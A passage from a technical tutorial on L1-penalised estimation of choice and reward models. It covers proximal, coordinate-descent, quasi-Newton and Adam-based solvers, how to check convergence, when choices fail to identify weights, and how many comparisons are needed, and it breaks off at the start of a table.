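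With many features, the largest safe step may be unnecessarily small, because the curvature at the current weights can be much lower than the maximum. Nikolovski and colleagues' variable-step method instead estimates the curvature as it runs, by dividing the change in the gradient by the distance moved. On a simulated linear regression with 800 features, 80 of them relevant, this cut the number of iterations from 229 to 69 and the time from 38 seconds to 14. They also ran Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, with the L1 term included. It did worse than the variable-step method on all the simulated data and was unstable in later iterations. On a real data set of house prices with 18 features, Adam beat the fixed-step proximal method and was ahead of all the other methods for the first few iterations, but the variable-step method finished ahead of it.

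The basic method is known as *ISTA*, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, although *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) keeps that name for least-squares problems. Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published an accelerated version, *FISTA*, in 2009. It takes the same step from a point slightly further along the direction of travel:

y = θ(now) + c · (θ(now) − θ(previous)), then θⱼ(next) = S(yⱼ + αgⱼ(y), αλ).

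The factor c is (t − 1)/t′, where t starts at 1 and its next value is t′ = (1 + √(1 + 4t²))/2. The first three values of c are 0, 0.28 and 0.43, and it keeps rising towards 1.

Zhu and Huang (2026), in *Proximal Adam algorithm for nonsmooth composite optimization*, quote the standard guarantees for convex problems. After N steps, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most order 1/N for the basic method and 1/N² for FISTA. Cutting the guaranteed error a hundredfold may therefore take a hundred times as many steps with the basic method and ten times as many with FISTA. FISTA's objective can rise for a few steps, so programmers often reset c to 0 when it does.

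Both methods need only a gradient and one line of thresholding, so they suit unusual models. For instance, *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses FISTA to estimate the feature weights in a model that also gives each item its own strength.

### Coordinate descent

*Coordinate descent* updates one weight at a time and holds the others fixed. Write hⱼ for the curvature of −ℓ along weight j. For choices between pairs, it is the sum of σ(1 − σ)·zⱼ² over the choices, where σ is the fitted probability of the observed choice and zⱼ is the difference in feature j. The update is

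θⱼ ← S(θⱼ + gⱼ/hⱼ, λ/hⱼ).

This is a proximal step in which each weight has its own step size, 1/hⱼ. With 18 balcony choices and θ = 0, the surplus is 8 and the curvature is 5, so the update gives 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.80. Repeating the update with the new surplus and curvature gives 0.847, which is correct to three decimals. With 13 balcony choices, the update gives S(0.6, 0.8) = 0.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) built their R package, glmnet, around coordinate descent, and reported in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* that it was considerably faster than competing methods. The package now covers linear, logistic, multinomial, Poisson and Cox models. Coordinate descent works well on sparse problems partly because most weights are zero and stay zero, so a program can spend nearly all its time on the few nonzero weights and check the rest occasionally.

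The package also computes a *path* of estimates over many values of λ, which analysts need anyway because they rarely know the right λ in advance. The path begins at the smallest λ that sets every weight to zero. This λ equals the largest absolute surplus at θ = 0, which is 3 in the example with m = 13. The package then lowers λ in small steps and starts each fit from the previous solution, which is already close to the new one.

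Epidemiologists face the same estimation problem in *case-crossover* studies, which compare a person's exposures just before an accident with the same person's exposures at an earlier time. The likelihood is that of a logit choice between two options, with the accident period as the one "chosen". Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies*, wanted to find which of many medicines were linked to road accidents. In each round, they replaced the negative log-likelihood with a quadratic approximation at the current weights and minimised that plus the penalty by coordinate descent. They then checked that the full step lowered the true objective enough, and shortened it if it didn't. This check is useful because the approximation can be poor far from the current weights.

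They also found that, as of October 2014, the logistic routine in glmnet failed to converge without an intercept when every response had the same code, which happens if every row is "chosen minus rejected". Reversing the order of the two options in a random half of the pairs avoids this problem. In those pairs, z changes sign and the response is coded as 0 instead of 1, but the likelihood stays the same because 1 − σ(−u) = σ(u). The analyst should still leave out the intercept, unless people might favour whichever option came first.

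With three or more options, glmnet's multinomial model is the wrong one because it gives each option its own weights on facts about the chooser. The model here has one set of weights on facts about the options. *Fast Estimation of Multinomial Logit Models* (Hasan, Wang and Mahani, 2014) illustrates the difference with data on where people went fishing, in which the price depends on whether a person fishes from a beach or a boat but their income does not. Packages for conditional logistic regression, such as clogitLasso and clogitL1, fit the model with one set of weights. So does software for an L1-penalised Cox model, if it allows each menu to be a separate stratum.

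### Quasi-Newton methods that allow for the kink

Coordinate descent slows down when features are highly correlated, because lowering the objective may require two weights to change together. Quasi-Newton methods can change them together, but they need some way to handle the penalty's kink at zero.

*OWL-QN* (orthant-wise limited-memory quasi-Newton), which Galen Andrew and Jianfeng Gao introduced in 2007, relies on the fact that the penalty is linear as long as no weight changes sign. Each iteration has four steps:

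- Compute a slope for every weight. For a non-zero weight it is −gⱼ + λ·sign(θⱼ). For a zero weight it is λ − gⱼ if gⱼ > λ, −λ − gⱼ if gⱼ < −λ, and 0 otherwise.
- Choose a direction from these slopes with a curvature estimate based on the log-likelihood alone, so that the kink can't corrupt it. Drop any component of the direction that points uphill by its own slope.
- Fix the sign that each weight may have during this iteration. A non-zero weight keeps its sign, and a zero weight may move only downhill.
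- Search along the direction for a point with a lower objective, and set to zero any weight that would cross to the wrong sign.

In the balcony example, the slope at 0.05 is 1.25, so the method moves left, and any step that would cross zero stops at zero. There the surplus of 3 is below λ, so the slope is 0 and the method finishes. The method stores only a few past steps rather than a full matrix of curvatures, so it can handle millions of features, such as word counts.

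Another way is to remove the kink by writing each weight as θⱼ = pⱼ − qⱼ, with both parts at least zero, and replacing |θⱼ| with pⱼ + qⱼ, which is linear. At the minimum, at least one part is zero, because if both were positive, subtracting the same amount from each would lower the penalty without changing θⱼ. The problem has twice as many variables, but any solver that accepts lower bounds can handle it, including the L-BFGS-B routine in SciPy. In the example, the slopes at p = q = 0 are λ − g = 1 and λ + g = 7. Both are positive and neither variable can go below zero, so the solver stops at an exact zero.

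Similarly, *DiscreteModel.fit_regularized* in the Python library statsmodels adds a variable uⱼ for each weight θⱼ, requires −uⱼ ≤ θⱼ ≤ uⱼ, and penalises uⱼ instead of |θⱼ|. It passes this smooth problem to SLSQP, which may meet the constraints only approximately, so a final step sets the weights that ought to be zero to exactly zero. By default, this step identifies them using the optimality condition, but it can instead drop weights smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. The method is convenient for a survey with a few dozen features but becomes slow with thousands, because SLSQP handles full matrices at each iteration.

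Newton's method works well for the refitting step described earlier, and none of these other methods is needed, because the objective is smooth once the analyst has fixed the support and dropped the penalty. On 1,182 fishing trips with 11 weights, the package by Hasan and colleagues converged in seven iterations and 0.04 seconds.

### Adam and weight decay

People who train reward models usually work in a deep-learning library, where the easiest way to get an L1 penalty is to add it to the loss and run Adam. Yao and colleagues did this for the last layer of their fine-tuned reward models. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of its squared slope, and it moves the weight by

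α · (average slope) / dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the square root of the second average plus a small constant. Weights with large or noisy slopes therefore take smaller steps relative to the slope.

With the penalty in the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by dⱼ too. If dⱼ is 10 for one feature and 0.1 for another, the same λ pulls the second weight towards zero a hundred times as fast. The minimum stays the same, because Adam scales the likelihood's gradient by the same factor, but the estimate can differ if training stops early. Reward-model training often stops after a single pass through the data. By then, the weight on an irrelevant feature with noisy gradients may still be well away from zero, while the weight on a useful feature with small gradients has already shrunk. Even after the weights have had time to settle, the penalty's kink at zero leaves those that should be zero hovering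 within a few step sizes of it.

The fix is to take the penalty out of the loss and soft-threshold each weight after each Adam step, using a threshold of αλ/dⱼ, as in Zhu and Huang's version. With the same threshold αλ for every weight, a non-zero weight settles where gⱼ = λdⱼ instead of gⱼ = λ, which in effect gives each feature a different prior. The same problem can arise in any method that puts Adam's direction inside a proximal step, as *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) does for part of a neural network's training.

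Zhu and Huang proved that their method converges under fairly standard conditions, and tested it on a lasso problem with 40 unknowns. In 356 steps it brought the objective from 9.8 above its minimum to 0.0001 above. A version without momentum came within 10⁻⁹ of the minimum in 40 steps. The second run used a step size 18 times as large, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives little reason to prefer Adam for a small convex problem. Both runs used exact gradients, while deep-learning code normally estimates them from small batches.

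Training on batches also makes it harder to get exact zeros. Suppose the program uses one of the 20 balcony choices at a time and multiplies its surplus by 20 to estimate the total. At θ = 0, the estimate is +10 if the person took the balcony and −10 if not. Both are larger in size than λ = 4, so any step from zero moves the weight, although the true surplus is only 3 and the weight should stay at zero. Larger batches reduce this noise, and a final stretch of training on all the data removes it.

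*Weight decay*, a standard setting in these libraries, can't replace an L1 penalty because it gives no exact zeros. In AdamW, the most common version, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − αω, where α is the learning rate and ω is the decay rate. This shrinks the weights as a Gaussian prior would. The shrinkage can also be very weak. Yao and colleagues trained with a decay rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Under AdamW's rule, each step would then remove a millionth of each weight, and one pass through 76,300 comparisons in batches of eight would remove about 1 percent.

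Recent work on sparse neural networks uses both penalties and hard limits. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) calls its strategy "proximal" but puts the L1 term in Adam's loss, along with a second penalty that pulls every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. On a heart disease data set, the resulting rule used 5 of 22 inputs. On problems where many inputs mattered, the L1 term removed useful weights too early and left a network that gave the same answer for every case. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) also tests a version of AdamW that keeps only the three largest weights in each row after every step and sets the rest to zero. This gives exact zeros, but the analyst must know how many weights to keep, and the problem is no longer convex.

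For a reward model with fixed features, the simplest solution is to compute the estimate outside the deep-learning library. You can run the language model once on each answer, save the features, and give the differences between paired answers to a solver made for L1 problems. With 2,048 features (the number in one of Yao and colleagues' models) and 3,200 comparisons, the table of differences takes up about 52 megabytes, which is a small problem for coordinate descent.

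If the developer trains the earlier layers too, the objective isn't convex and none of the guarantees apply. The penalty also loses some of its meaning, because training can double the features and halve the last layer's weights, which halves the penalty without changing any reward. This is the same problem as the choice of units, except that training can now change the units.

### How to check the answer

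Convexity makes the result easy to check. The most direct test is to compute the surplus gⱼ for every feature at the weights the solver returned and see whether the optimality condition holds to within a small tolerance.

This test shows whether the weight of 0.003 should be zero. The surplus at that weight is 13 − 20σ(0.003) = 2.985, and a non-zero weight needs a surplus equal to λ. If λ = 4, the solver hasn't finished and the weight should be zero. If λ = 2.985, the condition holds and the weight should be non-zero.

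A solver's message that it has converged is weaker evidence. Many programs stop when the objective changes by less than some small fraction, which can also happen because the steps are tiny. For the person with 18 balcony choices, the first step of a proximal method with a step size of one millionth lowers the objective by about one part in a million, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would stop the program at a weight of 0.000004 instead of 0.85. A small gradient of the log-likelihood doesn't show convergence either, because at the minimum that gradient equals ±λ for every non-zero weight. Nikolovski and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01, and one of their stopping rules was a gradient below 0.001, which no solution with a non-zero weight could satisfy.

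If the solver returns many tiny weights, you can test them by setting them all to zero and recomputing the objective. With λ = 4, replacing 0.003 with 0 lowers the objective by 0.003, so zero is better. If the objective rises by more than the solver's tolerance, at least one of the deleted weights should be nonzero. Deleting them all at once is best because ten small weights on correlated features can matter together even when none matters alone. Restarting the solver from the new point then shows whether any of them become nonzero again.

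A second solver of a different type is a good test of both the code and the convergence. The two solvers must minimise the same function, but packages differ in whether they average the loss over choices, standardise the features or add an intercept. For example, glmnet averages the loss over choices, while statsmodels sums it. Computing the objective for both sets of weights with one's own function is safer than comparing the values the packages print.

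If the two values differ, the solver with the higher one hasn't converged. If the values are equal but the weights differ, there may be more than one best set of weights, as when the data include rent in both euros and dollars. Comparing the utility differences between the options in the data can check this, because all the best solutions give the same differences.

Features that are nearly duplicates can look like exact duplicates. The objective is then almost flat in some direction, and a solver can stop far from the minimum even though the objective is close to its lowest value. With a curvature of 0.0001 in that direction, weights that are off by 0.14 raise the objective by only a millionth. A tighter tolerance will bring the two solvers' estimates together in this case, but not when the features are exact duplicates.

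## When do choices fail to determine the weights?

Choices fail to determine the weights when two different lists of weights give the same probability to every choice a person made. More choices between the same options can't distinguish the two lists, so the weights an optimiser returns can mean very little even if it finds the exact minimum. Weights are *identifiable* if no other weights give the same probabilities. The L1 penalty makes failures easy to miss because it usually produces a short, definite-looking list of features whether or not the choices support it.

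### Features that never differ

If every flat in a survey has a balcony, the balcony adds the same amount to every flat's utility. That amount cancels when flats are compared, so a balcony weight of 0 fits the choices as well as a weight of 50. The weights on facts about the chooser, such as income, can't be determined either, because those facts are the same for every flat.

For such a feature, the surplus (chosen total minus predicted total) is exactly zero under any weights. The MAP estimate is therefore zero for any λ, the same as for a feature that varied in every pair and made no difference. The full posteriors differ, because the balcony's stays equal to the prior while the other feature's narrows as choices accumulate. An analyst who reports only the MAP estimate should at least check which features varied before listing the ones people ignored.

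Choices can fail to determine the separate weights of two features even when both features vary. Suppose every pair sets a bright flat with a balcony against a dark flat without one, so that the choice depends only on the sum of the two weights. A second kind of pair, a bright flat without a balcony against a dark flat with one, depends on the difference between the weights. If the person takes the first flat 73 percent of the time in both kinds of pair, the sum and the difference are both 1, so light has a weight of 1 and the balcony has a weight of 0. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, use four options of this kind to show that features can link comparisons that have no option in common. In the original Bradley–Terry model, where each flat has its own strength, these choices would not determine how the flats in one pair compare with those in the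 other.

In general, let Z be the table with one row of feature differences for each pair, so that Zθ lists the utility differences. Any change v in the weights for which Zv = 0 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so more choices of the same kind don't help distinguish θ from θ + v. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use language-model users' choices between answers to estimate how much each user cares about each of several quality scores. They point out that the uncertainty in the weights depends on the directions in which the answers' scores differ as well as on the number of comparisons.

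### Strong preferences and low noise look the same

A large weight may reflect a strong preference or just low noise. Doubling both the weights θ and the noise level τ changes no choice probability, so choices determine only the ratio θ/τ. For this reason, Li and Xu treat the noise level as fixed, and set it to 1 in most of their examples. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) wants to measure the inverse noise level itself, as a sign of how closely an agent follows its own utilities. But choice probabilities depend on it only through its product with the utility differences, so Helzner has to fix the two ends of the utility scale first.

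When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, somebody sets the noise level directly. The model gives each answer a score, and the software then samples an answer at a chosen *temperature*. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this temperature is exactly the scale of the Gumbel noise in the logit model. Even then, the choice probabilities depend on the temperature only through its ratio to the unknown factor that converts utility into scores.

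With an L1 penalty, as noted earlier, the noisier of two people with the same tastes tends to get more zero weights. Suppose two tenants, Ana and Ben, have the same values, but Ben's noise level is twice Ana's. For each of three features, both see 100 pairs of flats that differ only in that feature, and both choose at exactly the rates their utilities imply. With λ = 10 the estimates are:

| Feature | Value to both | Ana (noise 1) | Ben (noise 2) |
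|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Short commute | 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Balcony | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |

Ben picks the flat with the balcony 56 times out of 100. His surplus of about 6 is below the threshold of 10, so he appears to ignore balconies even though he slightly favors them. Ana picks it 62 times, which puts her surplus above the threshold.

Without the penalty, Ben's weights would be half of Ana's, and light's weight would be 1.5 times the commute's for both. With the penalty, that ratio is 1.7 for Ana and 3.6 for Ben. Refitting the selected features without the penalty restores the ratio of 1.5, but Ben's model still omits the balcony.

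Asking Ben every question twice would not show whether he is careless or has no strong preference between the flats, because either could bring his choice probabilities close to one half and make his answers inconsistent. Dividing all the weights by the weight on rent removes the noise level and gives each feature a price in euros. Comparing two people's noise levels requires a further assumption, for instance that a euro matters equally to both. Ben's case is a mild example of the wider difficulty of separating what people value from how badly they choose.

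### A free noise level cancels the penalty

It may seem better to estimate the noise level than to fix it. With an L1 penalty on the weights, this goes badly wrong. Write β for the inverse noise level, 1/τ. The objective is now

−ℓ(βθ) + λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|,

minimised over both β and θ. Divide every weight by 100 and multiply β by 100. The likelihood depends only on the product, so it stays the same, while the penalty falls to a hundredth of its size.

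For the person who chose the balcony 13 times out of 20, with λ = 4 and β fixed at 1, the best weight is 0, which gives an objective of 13.86. The unpenalised weight of 0.62 gives 15.43. If β can vary too, the objective falls to 13.20 at β = 10 and θ = 0.062, and to 12.97 at β = 100 and θ = 0.0062. It keeps falling towards 12.95, its lowest value without the penalty, but never reaches it, so the objective has no minimum. The product βθ approaches the maximum likelihood estimate, and the program stops when it reaches its tolerance or time limit. A trainable temperature or scaling layer in deep-learning code can cause this unintentionally.

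The simplest remedy is to fix β at 1, as the earlier sections did. Another is to use a prior that penalizes very large values of β. If log β has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mode of the joint posterior over θ and log β again gives a weight of 0 for 13 balcony choices. For 18 choices it gives βθ = 1.79, compared with 0.85 when β is fixed. Raising β while holding βθ constant reduces the penalty on θ more when the preference is strong, so this prior shrinks strong preferences less. The choices depend on β only through the product βθ, so the gap between 0.85 and 1.79 comes entirely from the prior.

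Shen and colleagues instead fix the scale of the weights by requiring them to be nonnegative and sum to 1. They put a normal prior on the logarithm of the noise level, τ. They need a separate noise level because they also rescale each comparison so that its largest feature difference is 1. If τ were fixed at 1, no choice probability could then exceed 0.73. Choices can determine the ratio of weight to noise level. In simulations from their own model with only 10 or 25 comparisons, their 90 percent intervals for this ratio contained the true value about 89 percent of the time.

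An L1 penalty has no effect under their constraint, though. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, their absolute values also sum to 1, so the penalty is constant and doesn't favor sparse weights. They use a different prior on the weights.

### Features that always move together

Suppose every flat with a balcony also faces south, and no other flat does. A person chooses between a flat with both features and a flat with neither 20 times, and takes the one with both 18 times. With λ = 4, the two weights should sum to 0.85. The penalty doesn't determine how to divide that sum between them, because 0.85 and 0, 0 and 0.85, and 0.425 for each all have the same likelihood and the same sum of absolute values. Weights with opposite signs get a larger penalty. For example, 1.85 and −1 also sum to 0.85, but their absolute values sum to 2.85.

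The reported support then depends on the solver. Starting from zero, the coordinate descent update from the previous section gives 0.80 to whichever feature comes first in the data file and 0.05 to the other. A version that minimises exactly along each weight gives all the weight to the first. Proximal gradient treats the two columns alike and gives 0.42 to each. All three are correct solutions, and only flats with one feature but not the other could show which of them describes the person. A survey designer can invent such flats, but an analyst of signed leases can use only those already in the data.

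For linear regression, *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that no two solutions give the same feature opposite signs, and shows how to compute each weight's range across all solutions. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting one arbitrary solution. The paper also proves that the solution is unique with probability one when the features follow a continuous distribution. That result doesn't cover flats described by balconies, lifts and numbers of rooms, because these features are not continuous. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a small example in which about 32 percent of samples have infinitely many solutions.

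Analysts can also adopt a rule for splitting the weight. Li and Xu add a constraint that removes any part of the weights the choices can't determine. In this example, it would give the balcony and the southern aspect equal weights. The elastic net does the same by adding a small squared penalty. These rules make the answer reproducible, but they add no evidence about which feature the person wanted.

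Without any penalty the problem is worse, because weights of 100 and −99 fit as well as 1 and 0. Bondade (2026) encountered this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, which used typing data from 85 people, 42 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The study models each keystroke as a logit choice between five possible pauses before the next key, and estimates each person's weights by plain maximum likelihood. Of the four original features, one compared the pause with a ten-keystroke average of the person's recent pauses, and another compared it with only the last pause. The average and the last pause were usually so close that the two features had a correlation of 1.000 across the five options in a typical context, so the fit divided the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

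Bondade merged the duplicate features into one, which was clearly right. Bondade also credits the merger with fixing another problem. In the original model, 17.6 percent of people had a positive weight on speed, which Bondade took to be the wrong sign. But after the merger the weight was negative for 77 percent of people, so there were at least as many exceptions as before. Exact duplicates shouldn't affect a third feature's weight anyway, because the choices still determine the sum of the duplicates' weights. A likelier cause of the positive weights is the correlation between speed and the merged feature, which remained at 0.946.

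The final speed weight correlated at −0.61 with the severity of motor symptoms, and it was very similar when people typed again weeks or months later. This is good evidence that the weight measures something stable, but weaker evidence that it measures a preference for speed, since a weight that absorbs part of another feature's effect can be just as stable. When Bondade represented the possible pauses differently, the correlation changed to +0.41. Bondade also acknowledges that the model can't separate the strength of a typist's preference from the randomness of the typing.

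### Recoding a category

District is a *categorical* feature with four values, which are centre, north, south and east. Analysts usually choose one district as the reference, give it a weight of zero, and measure the other weights relative to it. Suppose being in the centre adds 1 to a flat's utility and the other three districts are equally good. If the north is the reference, the only non-zero weight is the centre's, which is 1. Changing the reference to the centre gives the other three districts weights of −1 each. This leaves every choice probability the same but triples the sum of the absolute weights.

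The penalised estimates can therefore disagree about whether location matters. Suppose the person compares a central flat with a northern one in 20 pairs, with a southern one in 20 and with an eastern one in 20, and picks the central flat 13 times in each set. Let λ be 4. With the north as the reference, the centre has a surplus of 9, so it gets a weight of log(35/25), or 0.34, and the person appears to like the centre. With the centre as the reference, each of the other districts has a surplus of −3, which is smaller in size than λ, so every weight is zero and the person appears not to care about district.

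*Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011), which uses data on the rents of flats, explains that the lasso shrinks each category towards the reference category, so its selections are not very meaningful when the reference is arbitrary. Penalties that treat the categories as a group avoid this problem. More data may not solve it. *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso* (2015) shows that when effects may differ between groups, whether the basic method correctly identifies the nonzero effects in large samples depends on which group is the reference.

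In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) measured how much sparse estimates depend on the coding of variables in three published economic studies that used linear regression with many control variables. They changed only details that don't affect ordinary least squares, such as the reference category. In a study of Black workers' access to semi-skilled jobs in the American South after the Second World War, sparse estimates of the effect of wartime casualties ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, a spread of more than three standard errors. Ordinary least squares gave 0.12 under every coding. They also surveyed 47 papers that used sparse methods and found that 76 percent did not describe the coding well enough for a reader to reconstruct it.

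They recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of features is close to or above the number of observations. That advice doesn't carry over well to choices, because plain maximum likelihood in a logistic model already inflates the weights at five observations per feature. They also recommend that an analyst give a reason for expecting sparsity under the chosen coding, which does apply to choices. For example, suppose a tenant in an eight-floor building dislikes all floors above the third equally. Expressing this takes five non-zero weights if each floor has its own weight relative to the ground floor, but only one if a single feature represents "above the third floor".

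In a choice model, the analyst can also drop the reference and include all four districts. Adding a constant to all four weights changes no choice probability, so the L1-penalized fit uses the constant that minimizes the sum of absolute weights. In the example, this gives the centre 0.34 and the other districts zero. But this constant isn't always unique. If the person likes the centre and the north equally and dislikes the south and the east equally, the weights 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, −1, −1 have the same fit and the same penalty.

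### When some weights predict every choice

For the person who takes the balcony 20 times out of 20, the maximum likelihood estimate of the balcony's weight is infinite. This problem is called *separation*, and it occurs when some weights predict every observed choice. Unlike in the failures above, the weights may still be identifiable. If the person's true weight is 3, the chance of 20 balconies in a row is about 38 percent, and further choices would eventually include an exception.

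With a Laplace prior, the estimate is log[(20 − λ)/λ], which is 2.94 for λ = 1, 5.29 for λ = 0.1 and 7.60 for λ = 0.01. The choices show that the weight is probably large, but only the prior determines how large. Li and Xu make the general point that a regulariser can keep an estimate finite even when the data are uninformative about its size.

Another penalty, the *Firth correction*, keeps the estimate finite whenever the weights are identifiable. In the balcony example, it adds half a choice to each side, which gives log(20.5/0.5), or 3.71. It has no λ to choose, but under separation the estimate still comes from the penalty, and the correction doesn't set weights to exactly zero.

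You can detect separation by reducing λ tenfold and then tenfold again. For the person with 18 balcony choices, the estimate rises from 1.73 to 2.14 and then levels off at 2.19. For the person with 20, it rises by about 2.3 each time. An analyst who sees the second pattern can report that the feature matters and in which direction, but shouldn't use its weight to calculate a price in euros.

### What sparsity repairs

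When there are more features than distinct comparisons, the choices can't determine an unrestricted list of weights. The table Z then has more columns than rows, so some non-zero change v to the weights always satisfies Zv = 0. But if only k weights are non-zero, the choices may still determine them.

Suppose a survey has just two kinds of pair. In the first kind, one flat is bright and has a lift, and the other has neither feature. In the second kind, one flat has a balcony and a lift, and the other has neither. There are three features but only two kinds of comparison. If only one feature matters, we can still tell which, because brightness affects only the first kind of pair, the balcony affects only the second, and the lift affects both equally.

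The answers to these two questions don't determine the weights if two features may matter. A person with a weight of 1 on the lift answers exactly like a person with a weight of 1 on light and 1 on the balcony. The L1 penalty favors the lift because its total weight is 1 instead of 2. If the person really cares about light and balconies, more answers to the same two questions will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

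In general, if every 2k columns of Z are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then no two different lists with at most k non-zero weights give the same choice probabilities. If two such lists θ and θ′ did give the same probabilities, they would give the same utility differences, so Z(θ − θ′) = 0. The vector θ − θ′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If it had any, the corresponding columns of Z would be linearly dependent, so θ = θ′.

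The condition is also necessary. If some 2k columns are dependent, then Zδ = 0 for some non-zero vector δ that is zero outside those columns. Let θ contain δ's entries on k of those columns and θ′ contain minus its entries on the other k, with zeros elsewhere. Each has at most k non-zero weights, and Zθ = Zθ′. In the example with four districts, the four columns of differences always sum to zero, so the condition can hold only for k = 1, but the two rival descriptions each had two non-zero weights.

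The *Kruskal rank* is the largest r for which every set of r columns is independent, and it has to be at least 2k. It can't exceed the number of rows, so finding ten relevant features takes at least 20 different comparisons, even if the person answers each one thousands of times. In principle, 20 could be enough for 1,000 candidate features. The condition is hard to check, though, because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 columns out of 1,000. Features drawn at random usually satisfy it, but feature lists that contain duplicates, full sets of categories, or totals alongside their parts don't.

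### Rankings of items with their own strengths

Liu and colleagues prove this rule for a richer model. Each item has its own strength, as in the original Bradley–Terry model, and features that change between comparisons raise or lower it. For example, a horse has its own ability, and its jockey and starting position can change from race to race. The data are rankings, which the model treats as a series of logit choices: the winner from the whole field, then the runner-up from the remaining horses, and so on.

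Their theorem has two conditions, which together are necessary and sufficient. First, the comparisons must connect all the items, so that the strengths share a scale. Second, every set of 2k columns of feature differences must be linearly independent after the analyst removes whatever part of each column the strengths could reproduce. A feature that never changes for a given item, such as a horse's colour, violates the second condition because the horse's strength can absorb its whole effect.

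The estimator minimises the negative log-likelihood plus an L1 penalty on the feature weights, and leaves the strengths unpenalised. Identifiability alone does not guarantee that it finds the right support. The proof needs several further conditions:

- The features and the true weights stay within fixed bounds, and each comparison involves a limited number of items.
- There are enough comparisons across every division of the items into two groups.
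- Separation does not occur when the model uses only the relevant features and the strengths.
- The relevant features are not close to being combinations of one another or of the strengths.
- No irrelevant feature resembles the relevant ones too closely. If we predict it from them, with the strengths accounted for, the absolute coefficients must sum to less than 1.

The lift example breaks the last condition if light and the balcony are the features that matter. The lift column is exactly the sum of their columns, so the coefficients are 1 and 1, which add up to 2.

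Under these conditions, and with enough comparisons, the estimate exists, is unique and includes no irrelevant feature, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of items grows. The proof starts from the model fitted with only the relevant features, then shows that the surplus of every other feature stays below λ, so adding those features changes nothing. For the estimate to include every relevant feature as well, the smallest true weight must exceed a constant times the larger of two terms. One is √(k·log(J + d)/n), where J is the number of items and n is the number of comparisons. The other accounts for the error from estimating all the strengths. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so nobody can use it to certify a particular data set.

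Liu and colleagues then simulated pairwise comparisons with 1,000 features, of which 30 or 50 had equal non-zero weights. The estimator almost never included an irrelevant feature. The probability that it found all the relevant ones rose sharply from near 0 to near 1 as their weights grew. This rise came at smaller weights when there were more items and comparisons, and at larger weights when more features were relevant. In a separate run with 300 items, the error in the weights grew roughly with the square root of k.

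These simulations test an easy case. The features were independent, so no irrelevant feature resembled the relevant ones. Comparisons ranged from about 4,900 for 100 items to about 60,000 for 500 items, so there were always several times as many comparisons as features.

The real data were harder: 1,114 Hong Kong horse races between 2015 and 2017, with 1,796 horses and 2,879 candidate features, including recent form, starting position, the weight carried, the records of jockeys and trainers, and many interactions. Liu and colleagues fitted the model to the first 885 races and kept 103 features. On the remaining 229 races, they compared three versions:

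| Correct predictions in 229 races | Strengths only | L1 penalty | All features, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 16.6% | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| First two in order | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| First three in order | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0% |

The penalised model predicted 44 winners correctly, against 38 for the model with strengths only, a gap that could easily be chance. The evidence against using every feature is much stronger. Without the penalty, the average negative log-likelihood was 15.2 on the races used for fitting and 49.2 on new ones. With the penalty, it was 17.7 and 24.8. The penalty clearly reduced overfitting, but nobody knows which features truly affect a race, and good predictions can't show that the 103 features are the right ones.

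The largest weight shows why it is risky to read the list as a set of causes. It is the weight on a horse's average finishing position in past races, and it is positive (0.65), as if a worse record helped a horse to win. When Liu and colleagues left out the horses' own strengths, the same weight was −0.32. Their explanation is that the strengths already contain most of the information about ability, so among horses of equal estimated strength, a poor record marks one that has run below its ability. Setting the weight to zero reduced the share of correctly predicted winners to 16.6 percent, so it does help with prediction. But a past record and a strength partly measure the same thing, and because the strengths are not penalized, the model can overstate a horse's strength and use the record to correct it.

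## How many choices are needed to find the right features?

If the irrelevant features don't resemble the relevant ones, the number of choices needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant features, and only with the logarithm of the number of candidate features. Finding a weight a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many choices. If an irrelevant feature resembles the relevant ones too closely, the L1 penalty may select it however many choices people make.

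### Error rates with and without sparsity

Yao and colleagues worked out how fast the error can fall as the number of choices n grows. They treat the n pairs as fixed and only the answers as random. At most k of the d true weights are non-zero, and there are fixed limits on the size of the weights and on how far apart two options can be. For an estimate θ̂, the error (as before, the average squared mistake in the utility difference) is

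(1/n) · the sum over the n pairs of [(θ̂ − θ)·z]²,

where z is the difference between the two options' features. It covers only the pairs that people actually saw, and two duplicate features can swap weights without adding to it, so a small error doesn't show that the weights are right.

The rates below describe the worst case over all weights that meet the limits:

- Without sparsity, the best possible error is of order d/n.
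- With k non-zero weights, the best possible error is of order (k/n)·log(d/k).
- The L1 penalty is guaranteed a *slow rate* of √((k/n)·log d), however correlated the features are.
- It reaches a *fast rate* of (k/n)·log d if the features meet the restricted eigenvalue condition, explained below.

For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k·log(d/k) is about 46, compared with 1,000 for d. The table gives the number of choices each rate implies if every constant is 1.

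| Target error | No sparsity | Best with sparsity | L1, fast | L1, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
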